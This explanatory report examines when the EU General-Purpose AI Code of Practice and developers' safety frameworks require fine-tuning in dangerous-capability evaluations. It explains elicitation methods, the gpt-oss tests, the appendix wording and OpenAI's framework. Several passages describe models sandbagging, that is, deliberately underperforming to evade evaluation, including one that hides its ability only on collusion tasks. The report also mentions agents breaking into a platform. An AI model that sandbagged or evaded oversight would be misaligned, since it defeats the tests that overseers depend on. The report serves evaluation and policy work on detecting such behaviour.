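# When regulators might require fine-tuning in AI capability tests that decide a model's risk tier

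## Fine-tuning as a test method, and the decisions that depend on it

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, mostly in biology, cyberattacks and autonomous work. These capability evaluations help determine how heavily a developer must guard a model. But a model can easily score below its real ability if the testers word a task badly or give it no tools, or if the developer has trained it to refuse the task. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, is one of the strongest ways to close that gap. It is also costly, and no regulator is known to require it for every model.

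OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a model whose parameters ("weights") it planned to publish for anyone to download and retrain. On ProtocolQA, a biology test that asks for the error in a laboratory protocol, gpt-oss scored below the 54% that an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. OpenAI had to decide whether this was enough to show that the model fell short of its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and so did not need stronger safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a copy of gpt-oss on biology tasks, including a set built around protocol errors, and the copy still scored below the expert baseline. OpenAI counted this among its reasons for releasing the model.

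A different biology test in the same study gave the opposite result. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score roughly 20%. The release version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the release version would have recorded almost no ability.

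A risk tier is a level of dangerous capability that a developer or regulator defines in advance and ties to set safeguards. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published in July 2025, uses the term "systemic risk tier", while developers often use "capability threshold" for the line between tiers. Developers decide separately for each field whether a model has reached each tier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts three models at High for biology and for cybersecurity but below High for AI self-improvement. When OpenAI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, the company isolated its internal systems more strictly and encrypted saved copies of the model.

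Risk-tier decisions depend on threat models and safeguards as well as scores, but some tests have a numerical threshold for concern. In the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), on a model for biological research, OpenAI proposed 50% correct answers as the level of concern in a protein-binding test. If a model scores near such a threshold, losing a few points to poor testing can change its tier.

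### Ways to draw out ability

Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out a model's ability in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group that includes the EU, the UK and the US, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that too little effort hides ability (under-elicitation) and too much fitting to particular questions gives a misleading score.

Rewording the prompt takes fewer resources than any other method. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, then access to tools such as a command line or the internet, and then scaffolds, which are programs that guide the model through repeated steps. The gains can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a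 test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

Testers can also improve a model's performance by using more computing time, either letting it reason for longer or sampling many answers and keeping the best. The AI Security Institute cites research estimating that elicitation techniques improve performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. But more computing time does not always help. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer each biology question many times and took the most common answer, its performance did not improve.

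None of these methods alters the weights, but making a helpful-only model usually requires some training to remove refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers may train for refusal and usefulness at the same time. In that case no earlier version without refusals exists, and someone has to make one. For gpt-oss, a short extra stage of training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and left general ability intact.

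Training for a specific ability takes more work. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Testers then don't need worked solutions, but they do need a reliable way to score attempts and usually more computing power than supervised fine-tuning requires. The extra work does not guarantee a higher score. When Wallace and colleagues added supervised fine-tuning to their cyber tests, scores rose by no more than four percentage points.

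### What a fine-tuning test involves

The gpt-oss study is a convenient worked example because OpenAI described most of the steps.

1. Get access. The tester needs the weights, or the cooperation of someone who holds them. Developers have this automatically. Outside evaluators often do not: Bowen and colleagues found that they mostly tested models through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers, with the safeguards still on.

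2. Choose training tasks and keep them apart from the test. For the cyber tests, OpenAI trained on 264 hacking puzzles, mostly at high-school and college level, and reserved the professional puzzles for the final score. It also blocked websites that held solutions. The training has to match the ability in question: GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI trained further on biology but not specifically on virology, scored below its parent model on a virology test.

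3. Set a budget. OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical skill and a seven-figure sum in dollars for computing. The figure is really a claim about who might misuse the model, and a test with a different attacker in mind would need a different one.

4. Decide when to stop. Training for too long can fit a model to the practice tasks and make it worse at everything else. OpenAI used a separate set of puzzles, outside both the training and the final test, to choose the stopping point.

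5. Run the final test on the tuned and untuned models with the same tools and settings. A helpful-only version belongs in the comparison too. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, and a plain before-and-after score would have credited all of it to new skill.

The separation of tasks in the second step is easy to get wrong. For tests that adjust only prompts and settings, with no training, the International Network advises evaluators to explore on two to five items, tune on 70–80% of the rest as a starting point, and leave the remainder untouched until the final run. It calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The same mistake does more damage in fine-tuning, because a model can absorb far more detail from the practice items through training than through a reworded prompt.

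The evaluation organization METR (2024) offered a fuller rule for when to stop. In its example guidelines, basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools is the minimum. Evaluators then work through the model's failures on a practice set. They fix all the "spurious" ones, such as a refusal or a prompt cut short by the software, because these don't reflect the model's ability. They also try to train away real weaknesses, and may stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. A practice score far above the test score suggests overfitting. METR called these rules informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

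### Misuse by people and holding back by models

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes two questions that fine-tuning can answer. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or retraining it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model might do if something in real use unlocks behaviour that it did not show in the test. The main worry in the second case is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model.

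When the concern is human misuse, testers fine-tune the model to estimate what an attacker could do with it, so the result is only as good as the match between testers and attacker. Redwood Research gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who probably outnumber and are more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. No such team can represent everyone who might download an open-weight model, and training methods will keep improving after the download. The developer of a closed model can at least repeat the test as methods improve.

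When the worry is sandbagging, the developer trains the model to stop it from deliberately underperforming, so it doesn't matter whether an outsider could ever train it. A few examples may be enough, since "perform badly on this" is a simple rule for training to remove. Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities, beginning with Greenblatt and colleagues' *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), give this idea some support. But the training must include the behaviour on which the model sandbags. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. A model that sandbags only on colluding with other AI systems will keep sandbagging and pass if collusion is one of the test tasks.

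A harder objection, from Barnett and Thiergart, is that nobody can write training examples for an ability that humans lack or have not thought of. This matters less for a misuse test, because a human attacker faces much the same limit. It could be serious for a model acting by itself, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found. If the testers were stronger than the attackers, a low score after fine-tuning is therefore better evidence about misuse than about a model that may be holding back.

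### Teaching an ability or revealing it

A high score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret, because training may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two cases can start from exactly the same score, and that both can improve with more data.

The choice of training method does not settle the matter. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject the common view that supervised fine-tuning draws out old abilities while reinforcement learning discovers new ones. They ask whether the model could already produce the behaviour within a realistic budget of attempts. Reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point follows, in the ideal case, a simple rule:

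new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. If the model originally used a correct method a thousand times less often than a wrong one, the correct method becomes more common than the wrong one once its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. A rare success can therefore become the usual answer quite suddenly, although the model could always produce it. This kind of training cannot find a behaviour that never appears in any sample, because that behaviour earns no reward.

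Donoway and colleagues propose a measurement instead. Their "excess description length" (EDL) counts the useful information that a model absorbs from its training data:

EDL = (sum of the model's errors on each training example, taken just before it trains on that example) − (number of examples × the finished model's average error on new examples)

Suppose two models each start with an error of 2 bits per example and end at 0.5 bits after 100 examples. If the first model's error drops to 0.5 after three examples, its EDL is 3 × 1.5, or 4.5 bits. If the second improves evenly over the whole run, its EDL is about 75 bits. Their scores before and after fine-tuning are identical, but the first model's lower EDL suggests that it already had the ability and fine-tuning only brought it out.

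*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that applies the measure to several families of models, reports that revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, and that a single example was sometimes enough. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* provides a control by comparing model sizes. The same 29 worked examples recovered substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion parameters but brought small or even negative gains in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion. A large gain from very little training is therefore a decent sign that the ability was already there, but not proof, because the model may only have learned the expected answer format, which also happens quickly. The tasks in *Bits That Count* were things like arithmetic and reading comprehension, so its results are a weak basis for setting a cut-off for biological weapons.

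How much this matters depends on who can train the model. If a developer keeps the weights and offers only an API, customers can change prompts and build scaffolds but cannot retrain the model. They could not draw on an ability that takes long and expensive training to teach, so a tier based on the fine-tuned score would overstate the risk of misuse. But they might bring out a latent ability with a good prompt or a few hundred attempts. Offering only an API also may not prevent retraining. Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, and Bowen and colleagues cite research in which attackers readily got around the checks on it. Thieves could take the weights, and METR adds that a developer's own staff could modify the model.

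With open weights, anyone can do the same training, so an ability that fine-tuning teaches is as useful to a misuser as one it reveals, and the main question is how many resources it takes to obtain. The distinction still matters a little when a developer argues that a release adds nothing new. If the same data would teach the same skill to models that are already public, the new model contributes less than its fine-tuned score suggests. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models they compared with gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this understated what those models could do.

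In a test for sandbagging, fine-tuning produces a false alarm if it teaches the model a skill that the model wasn't hiding. Redwood Research says that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appeared in its prompt, so success after that sort of training is no evidence of a hidden skill. Evaluators can teach the model less by training it on tasks that are less like the test. But the more the tasks differ from the test, the more easily a model can do its best in training and hold back only on the test.

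## What the EU Code of Practice requires on elicitation

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the abilities of the most advanced models. Article 55(1), which the European Commission reproduced in the first draft of the Code in November 2024, requires these companies to evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The article does not mention fine-tuning. The detail is in the Code, mostly in a short appendix on elicitation.

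Signing the Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers elicitation. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have all published model weights, are not on the list. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. For signatories, the Commission plans to focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. Adherence does not conclusively prove compliance, but for most leading Western developers, whether EU rules require fine-tuning depends largely on how the appendix is read.

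### The wording of Appendix 3.2

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* sets out its elicitation rules in Appendix 3.2. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the chapter as independent experts.

Signatories must run their evaluations with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. As examples of how to do this, the appendix lists adapting computing time, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, and "conducting fine-tuning and prompt engineering".

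At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in their own risk scenarios and the model's expected use, for instance by testing with the same scaffolding or tools. Expected use includes products that the signatory is planning or considering. It also includes known uses of similar models, unless the signatory can rule out similar use of its own model.

These rules apply to the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before it places a model on the market. The Code's glossary treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as versions of the same model, so a developer could not easily argue that a fine-tuned copy is a different model from the one it plans to sell. Risk assessment generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

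The words "such as" in Appendix 3.2 can be read loosely, so that fine-tuning is always optional, or more strictly, so that the Code already requires it in some cases. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of a different part of the Code, shows the usual method of interpretation. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then turns to the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule. It also considers general principles of EU law, especially proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a reading should leave a rule with practical effect. For Appendix 3.2, the ordinary meaning favours the loose reading, while the surrounding text and the purpose favour the stricter one.

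### The case that fine-tuning is optional

The best evidence for the loose reading is in the glossary. It defines "including" as introducing an open-ended list whose items are the minimum required, but gives no such meaning to "such as" or "e.g.". Samwald and colleagues evidently knew how to make a list compulsory, but they used other words in Appendix 3.2.

Appendix 3.3, on testing safeguards, uses both mandatory and illustrative wording in one sentence. It requires tests "including under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The tests must therefore include adversarial pressure, but the Code doesn't specify which kind of attack to use.

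Other passages support the same reading. Recital (f) supports alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently. Appendix 3.4 gives testers access to a helpful-only model "if it exists", but does not require the developer to make one. A developer could therefore argue that a good scaffold, many attempts and any unrestricted version it already has are enough to meet the Code's elicitation requirements.

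The Code introduces fine-tuning with the words "such as", so a developer does not break the Code merely by leaving it out. But the developer must still *minimise* under-elicitation, and if fine-tuning is the only practical way to do that for a given model, the fact that it is listed as an example does not excuse leaving it out. Prompt engineering and tools are on the same list of examples, yet few people would accept a cyber test as state of the art if the testers gave the model no tools and never revised a prompt.

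### The case that the Code already requires it for some models

The strongest support for the stricter reading is the duty to match the capabilities of misuse actors, which the Code introduces with the words "will at least". Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a misuser can fine-tune them. If the developer's risk scenario includes someone with the money and skill to do so, a test that uses only prompts does not match that person's capabilities. OpenAI assumed attackers like this when it tested gpt-oss.

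It is less clear whether testers must fine-tune a closed model. They may not need to if they are matching customers who can only send prompts, but they probably do if the developer sells fine-tuning through its API or if thieves could take the weights. The Code requires signatories to specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, and its glossary describes one type of outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A developer that takes the threat of theft by such a group seriously should also consider that the group might fine-tune the stolen model.

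Signatories write their own risk scenarios, and Measure 2.2 requires only that these be "appropriate", including in number and level of detail. The Code sets a budget for the group that tries to steal a model but not for the person who fine-tunes it, so a developer could make its test easier by assuming an attacker with little money or skill. A developer could also argue that it needs to match the results attackers achieve, not the technique they use. If its helpful-only model with an excellent scaffold did as well as anything an attacker could train, that should be acceptable. But this would be hard to show without fine-tuning the model, or at least a very similar one, for comparison.

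The definition of "state of the art" also supports the stricter reading, though less strongly. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best available method, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Ordinary industry practice is therefore not enough. In its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), METR also treats best practices as something signatories must both meet and exceed.

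At the end of 2025, AI developers reported little use of fine-tuning for elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about one model each with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as scaffolding, tools and repeated attempts. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the institute found no mention of elicitation. The only extra training in the comparison was to make helpful-only versions, which Anthropic and OpenAI reported. The developers may have done more than they reported. If removing refusals is the accepted practice, a signatory has to do more than that, but not necessarily by fine-tuning, because a much better scaffold might also be at the forefront of research.

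Under recital (a), appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. "Often" leaves room for exceptions, and a recital guides interpretation without creating a duty of its own. Still, the recital suggests that a developer may need no further elicitation if a helpful-only model with good tools fails even the easy parts of a dangerous task. But if the model gets halfway through the task, a test without fine-tuning has not conclusively ruled out systemic risk.

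Two other passages show that the drafters wanted more than a test of the release version with a few good prompts. The glossary defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained". Measure 7.3 requires developers to report the risk with safeguards in place and, for comparison, the risk with the model "fully elicited" under Appendix 3.2.

The case for the stricter reading is much weaker for sandbagging. Appendix 3.2 names sandbagging as a risk to minimise, but neither of the two minimum requirements addresses it. Elicitation that only matches what a human attacker or an ordinary product would use may do nothing to expose a model that holds back on purpose. A duty to fine-tune would have to depend on the general words "minimise" and "state-of-the-art", and a developer could respond that it used another technique.

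### How the wording changed between drafts

Drafts have no legal force, but the changes between them help show what the drafters gave up and what they kept. The European Commission's first draft called for "best-in-class" elicitation and listed fine-tuning first among its examples. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December 2024 and was far more detailed.

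| Version | Level required | How fine-tuning appears | Misuse actors | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Best-in-class", to "fully elicit" capabilities | After "e.g." | No mention in the elicitation clause | Compute and engineering budgets, with no amounts |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "State-of-the-art", to "appropriately elicit" capabilities | After "could include, for example" | Match their "realistic" elicitation capabilities | Numerical targets for engineering hours |
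| Final text, July 2025 | "At least" state-of-the-art | After "such as by" | Match their elicitation capabilities, as a stated minimum | Adequate time, staff and compute |

The duty became firmer in several ways. The final text dropped the optional wording "could include". In the second draft, signatories only committed to "striving" to use methods that reduce sandbagging, whereas the final text requires techniques that minimise it. Matching misuse actors had been one of several aims and became a minimum. The final text also dropped the word "realistic", although the link to the developer's own risk scenarios partly serves the same purpose.

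The final text is harder to check than the second draft because its glossary no longer defines state-of-the-art elicitation. The draft defined it as the best-known combination of techniques for the model or comparable models, counting both the developer's internal methods and methods that others had documented well enough to reproduce. Under that definition, a developer would have found it very difficult to leave out fine-tuning if a published experiment had shown it beating every other method on a comparable model.

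The second draft of the Code also proposed targets for elicitation effort. For the most severe risks, it asked signatories to roughly match the elicitation effort they put into their leading research projects outside safety. The target was 75% of the engineering hours of the largest such project for the highest risk tiers, and 33% for lower tiers. Companies work hard to get good results from a model they plan to sell, and the targets would have made that effort the standard for safety tests. But a developer could have met them without any fine-tuning, because the targets covered engineering hours, not methods.

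The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, removed these performance indicators and said they were not expected in the final version. It kept a general commitment to state-of-the-art evaluations. It added that commitments might need to differ for models with freely released weights, because their developers have different tools for assessing and reducing risk.

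### Proportionality as a limit

Recital (c) is the main obstacle to the stricter reading. Under it, scrutiny is proportionate to the systemic risk, "in particular the level of detail in documentation and reporting", and signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Fine-tuning can be expensive, and developers have to guard any copy trained to do well at dangerous tasks. The second draft therefore included a request for tighter security around elicitation methods that make a model more dangerous.

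The third draft explained that a proportionate measure should be suitable for its purpose, necessary to achieve it, and not excessively burdensome in relation to it. The final glossary kept "suitable and necessary" in its definition of "appropriate" but left out the limit on excessive burdens. That limit still matters because proportionality is a general principle of EU law.

Suitability is the easiest of these to satisfy. Necessity depends heavily on the model. If a closed model does badly on every dangerous task even without refusals and with good tools, cheaper testing is enough to settle the question, and compulsory fine-tuning would be disproportionate. The case for fine-tuning is stronger if a model has some ability in biology and its developer is about to publish the weights. No cheaper test directly measures what an attacker could train that model to do, and the developer can't withdraw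 the weights if the estimate turns out to be too low. The burden on the developer may then justify requiring a modest training run instead of one costing seven figures, but it hardly justifies dropping the fine-tuning requirement altogether.

Relying on proportionality to skip the test is also circular. The developer needs to know the risk before it can decide how much scrutiny is proportionate, and a weak test makes the risk look small. The earlier drafts both addressed this by making the depth of testing depend on uncertainty as well as on the level of risk, and the third draft called for stricter measures where severe harm was uncertain. Recital (c) in the final text mentions only the risk. Recital (g) partly fills the gap by invoking the precautionary principle for risks that the available science cannot yet fully assess, but the only consequence it states is that signatories should take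 trends in AI development and adoption into account when they identify risks.

Proportionality therefore means that Appendix 3.2 does not require developers to fine-tune every model. It can still be read as requiring fine-tuning for open-weight models with a credible misuse scenario, because the duty to match misuse actors is explicit and the alternatives are poor. For a closed model near a risk tier, the case for requiring fine-tuning rests on recital (a) and is arguable either way. The text gives developers the most freedom when they suspect sandbagging.

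### Trigger points, safety margins and reports

The Code already contains triggers for a different kind of test, the "lighter-touch" evaluation. Under Measures 1.1 and 1.2, signatories choose and justify the points in a model's life when they will run these evaluations. They can define the points by, for example, time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools and settings available to the model. In its template, METR suggests a test whenever effective training compute doubles, after each later phase of training, and before a developer gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it.

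These light tests do not have to meet Appendix 3, including its elicitation standard. If the results are worrying, the developer has to look more closely or run the full assessment. Light tests are a sensible way to save money, but a model that refuses or sandbags in one may never produce a worrying result. This gap matters most while a model is in development or internal use, since the full assessment is compulsory before it goes on the market. A signatory can add a plan to publish weights to its own list of trigger points and specify fine-tuning as the test, but the Code does not expressly require this.

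The safety margin in Measure 4.1 gives developers an indirect reason to fine-tune. Signatories must include this margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the Code lists under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments among the things to consider. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a risk tier at 50% on a biology test, and its helpful-only model scores 41% without fine-tuning. If fine-tuning added 12 points to the developer's previous model, a sensible margin would be about 12 points, which would put the new model over the threshold. The developer could accept the higher tier and its safeguards, or it could fine-tune the new model and measure the gain instead of estimating it.

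How well this works depends on the size of the margin, which the Code does not set. The second draft required a "considerable" margin that represented potential under-elicitation, while the final text requires an "appropriate" one that takes it into account. A developer that has never fine-tuned a comparable model has little basis for choosing the size. The margin is required in addition to the duties in Appendix 3.2, so a wide margin doesn't by itself excuse poor elicitation.

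Reporting duties let the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, see what a developer did. Under Measure 7.3, the report that accompanies each model must describe how the developer elicited it and how scores compare across versions and test settings. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the developer accepts the risk, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their reasons for relying on a particular method and supply them if the AI Office asks. A developer that decided not to fine-tune an open-weight model should therefore be able to explain how its other techniques were state of the art. Developers need only publish a summary, and only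 if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Evidence that appears after release can reopen the assessment. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. These grounds can include better evaluation methods and developments that undermine the validity of the original tests. If outside researchers fine-tuned a published model and found much more ability than its developer had reported, the developer would probably have to repeat the full process. If the weights were already open, this would come too late to prevent the release, but it could change how the developer tests its next model.

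A model qualifies for lighter treatment under Appendix 2.2 if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, raise no materially different risk scenario, and have no known difference that could materially increase the risk. A switch from closed to open weights would often be such a difference. The status removes several duties, including the need for outside evaluators, but neither Measure 3.2 nor Appendix 3.2 lists an exemption from the elicitation standard. Developers must also run the comparison benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which refers back to Appendix 3. However, a later passage in Appendix 2.2 refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, so a developer could argue that less elicitation is enough.

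The choice of reference model creates another weakness. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, if its developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore compare a new model with an old one that nobody had fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. Even if the two scored equally without fine-tuning, the new model might improve more with it.

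Appendix 3.4 covers the resources for testing. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, access to gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a model's weights. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, covering design, debugging, the test itself and analysis. Computing budgets must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The same standards apply to independent outside evaluators. But the Code does not mention training runs in its passage on computing budgets, so an outside team that wanted to fine-tune would have to argue that a budget without a training run was not "adequate".

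### Official guidance so far

Under recital (i), signatories accept that the Code must be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. The AI Office could therefore settle much of the argument by explaining what matching misuse actors means when a model's weights are public. By early December 2026, it appeared to have published nothing on that point. The Commission's October 2026 legal study interprets Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk, but does not address the evaluation rules.

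The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, is the body most likely to discuss the question. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, the taskforce may give input on guidance documents, and the AI Office publishes only high-level summaries of its meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the third meeting dealt with forecasts of future capabilities and scenarios for harmful manipulation. At the fourth, on 17 July 2026, members discussed how information from real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, as well as clauses that let a developer change its safety approach when competitors deploy potentially unsafe models. CADE's account of that meeting, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*,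 does not mention elicitation, though a short public summary could easily leave it out.

*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), from the Commission's research centre, includes a method for measuring whether a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that can bring it under the stricter rules. The method combines benchmark scores and compares the result with a reference model. It also includes measures to stop companies from strategically underperforming on the benchmarks. A developer can get a low score by putting little effort into elicitation, even if the model itself isn't sandbagging.

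## What developers' safety frameworks say about fine-tuning

Under the Code, each signatory writes its own risk scenarios and testing plans. Several developers had published such documents well before the Code, usually as a "safety framework" or "policy". In these documents, a company defines its risk tiers, describes how it will test for them and lists the safeguards each tier requires. The documents are voluntary, and companies rewrite them often.

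Many developers' safety frameworks do not cover elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found it in the policies of seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. The paper found deployment safeguards in twelve policies. xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA were among the companies that covered safeguards but not elicitation.

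OpenAI and Anthropic also keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks under the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law, with its own tiered system for evaluating capabilities. But both companies still use their voluntary frameworks to judge how dangerous a model is.

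### OpenAI matches the test to the attacker's access

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the clearest statement of when to fine-tune. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. It described changes to monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention elicitation. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing Critical threshold. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a November system card that uses the same tiers.

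OpenAI intends its tests to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model OpenAI plans to deploy. Testers therefore use the most capable system settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that almost never refuses, made specially if necessary. They should also tailor these measures to "the level of expected access", for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

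For a closed model, OpenAI plans to remove refusals but does not commit to training the model on biology or hacking. For an open-weight model, it expects to do more. This is not a strict requirement, since "should" and "e.g." allow other choices, and OpenAI names no budget or training method. Still, releasing weights without first fine-tuning the model would go against the passage's only example. OpenAI did fine-tune gpt-oss four months later.

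The framework is less clear about access that falls between these two, such as customers fine-tuning a closed model through an API. OpenAI lists "enabling finetuning" beside "releasing weights" among the changes that can lead it to reassess an existing model, if the model's earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. If expected access is the standard, testers should then do whatever training customers could do, but the elicitation passage mentions only the release of weights.

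Access through theft probably does not count as "expected", because OpenAI does not plan to give thieves access. OpenAI addresses theft through security controls, but it requires controls of the High standard only once a model reaches the High tier. This is circular if a model is placed in a lower tier based on a test without fine-tuning, because a weak test then leads to lighter security around weights that a thief could fine-tune to make them more capable.

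A similar problem arises when OpenAI fine-tunes its own models. Under a footnote in its framework, a model fine-tuned from one below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. OpenAI therefore usually relies on the parent model's result. If the parent was not fine-tuned for its test, OpenAI has less evidence of how much capability a specialised version might gain.

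OpenAI's framework also does not require a fine-tuning test when a model scores just below a threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds" that it sets in advance. If the scores stay below those thresholds, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing, laboratory studies or independent evaluations. These are only examples, so the group could ask for a fine-tuning test.

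### A lower bound used as an answer

OpenAI also warns that any one-time elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. This warning applies to tests with fine-tuning too.

Treating a test score as a lower bound is sensible, but it makes it harder to show that a model belongs below a risk tier. Suppose the threshold for concern on a test is 54% and a model scores 50%. If 50% is a lower bound, the model's real ability is between 50% and 100%, so the test has not shown that it is below the threshold. To decide that the model is below the tier, OpenAI needs to estimate how much more capability an attacker could draw out of it. OpenAI writes that it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments, monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. It does not give the size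 of any allowance for this uncertainty or a date for the next test.

Fine-tuning raises the lower bound that a test sets on a model's capability, and it measures part of what evaluators would otherwise have to guess. The result is still a lower bound, because someone may later find better training data or a better method. Fine-tuning is most useful before OpenAI releases a model's weights, because the company could not reverse the release.

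OpenAI classes sandbagging as a research topic and not yet as a main risk category. Its framework offers two possible responses: evaluators can find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or use "a conservative upper bound" based on results where the model did not sandbag. OpenAI does not mention fine-tuning here. The second option would let OpenAI assign a higher tier without further training, but the framework does not explain how to calculate the bound. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch welcomed the new research categories but doubted that OpenAI had a real plan for models that undermine safeguards, a closely related category.

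For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each main category and its reasons for deploying the model, though it may shorten or redact these to protect safety or intellectual property. The scope would presumably include any fine-tuning test, but OpenAI does not promise to say whether it ran one or, if it didn't, why not.

### Anthropic's change from a fixed budget to a "strong argument"

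Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has become steadily less specific about elicitation since its first version in September 2023. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that version called for the company to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the point at which they would become dangerous.

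GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had at that time committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A test that missed an ability could therefore have let the company continue when its policy called for a pause.

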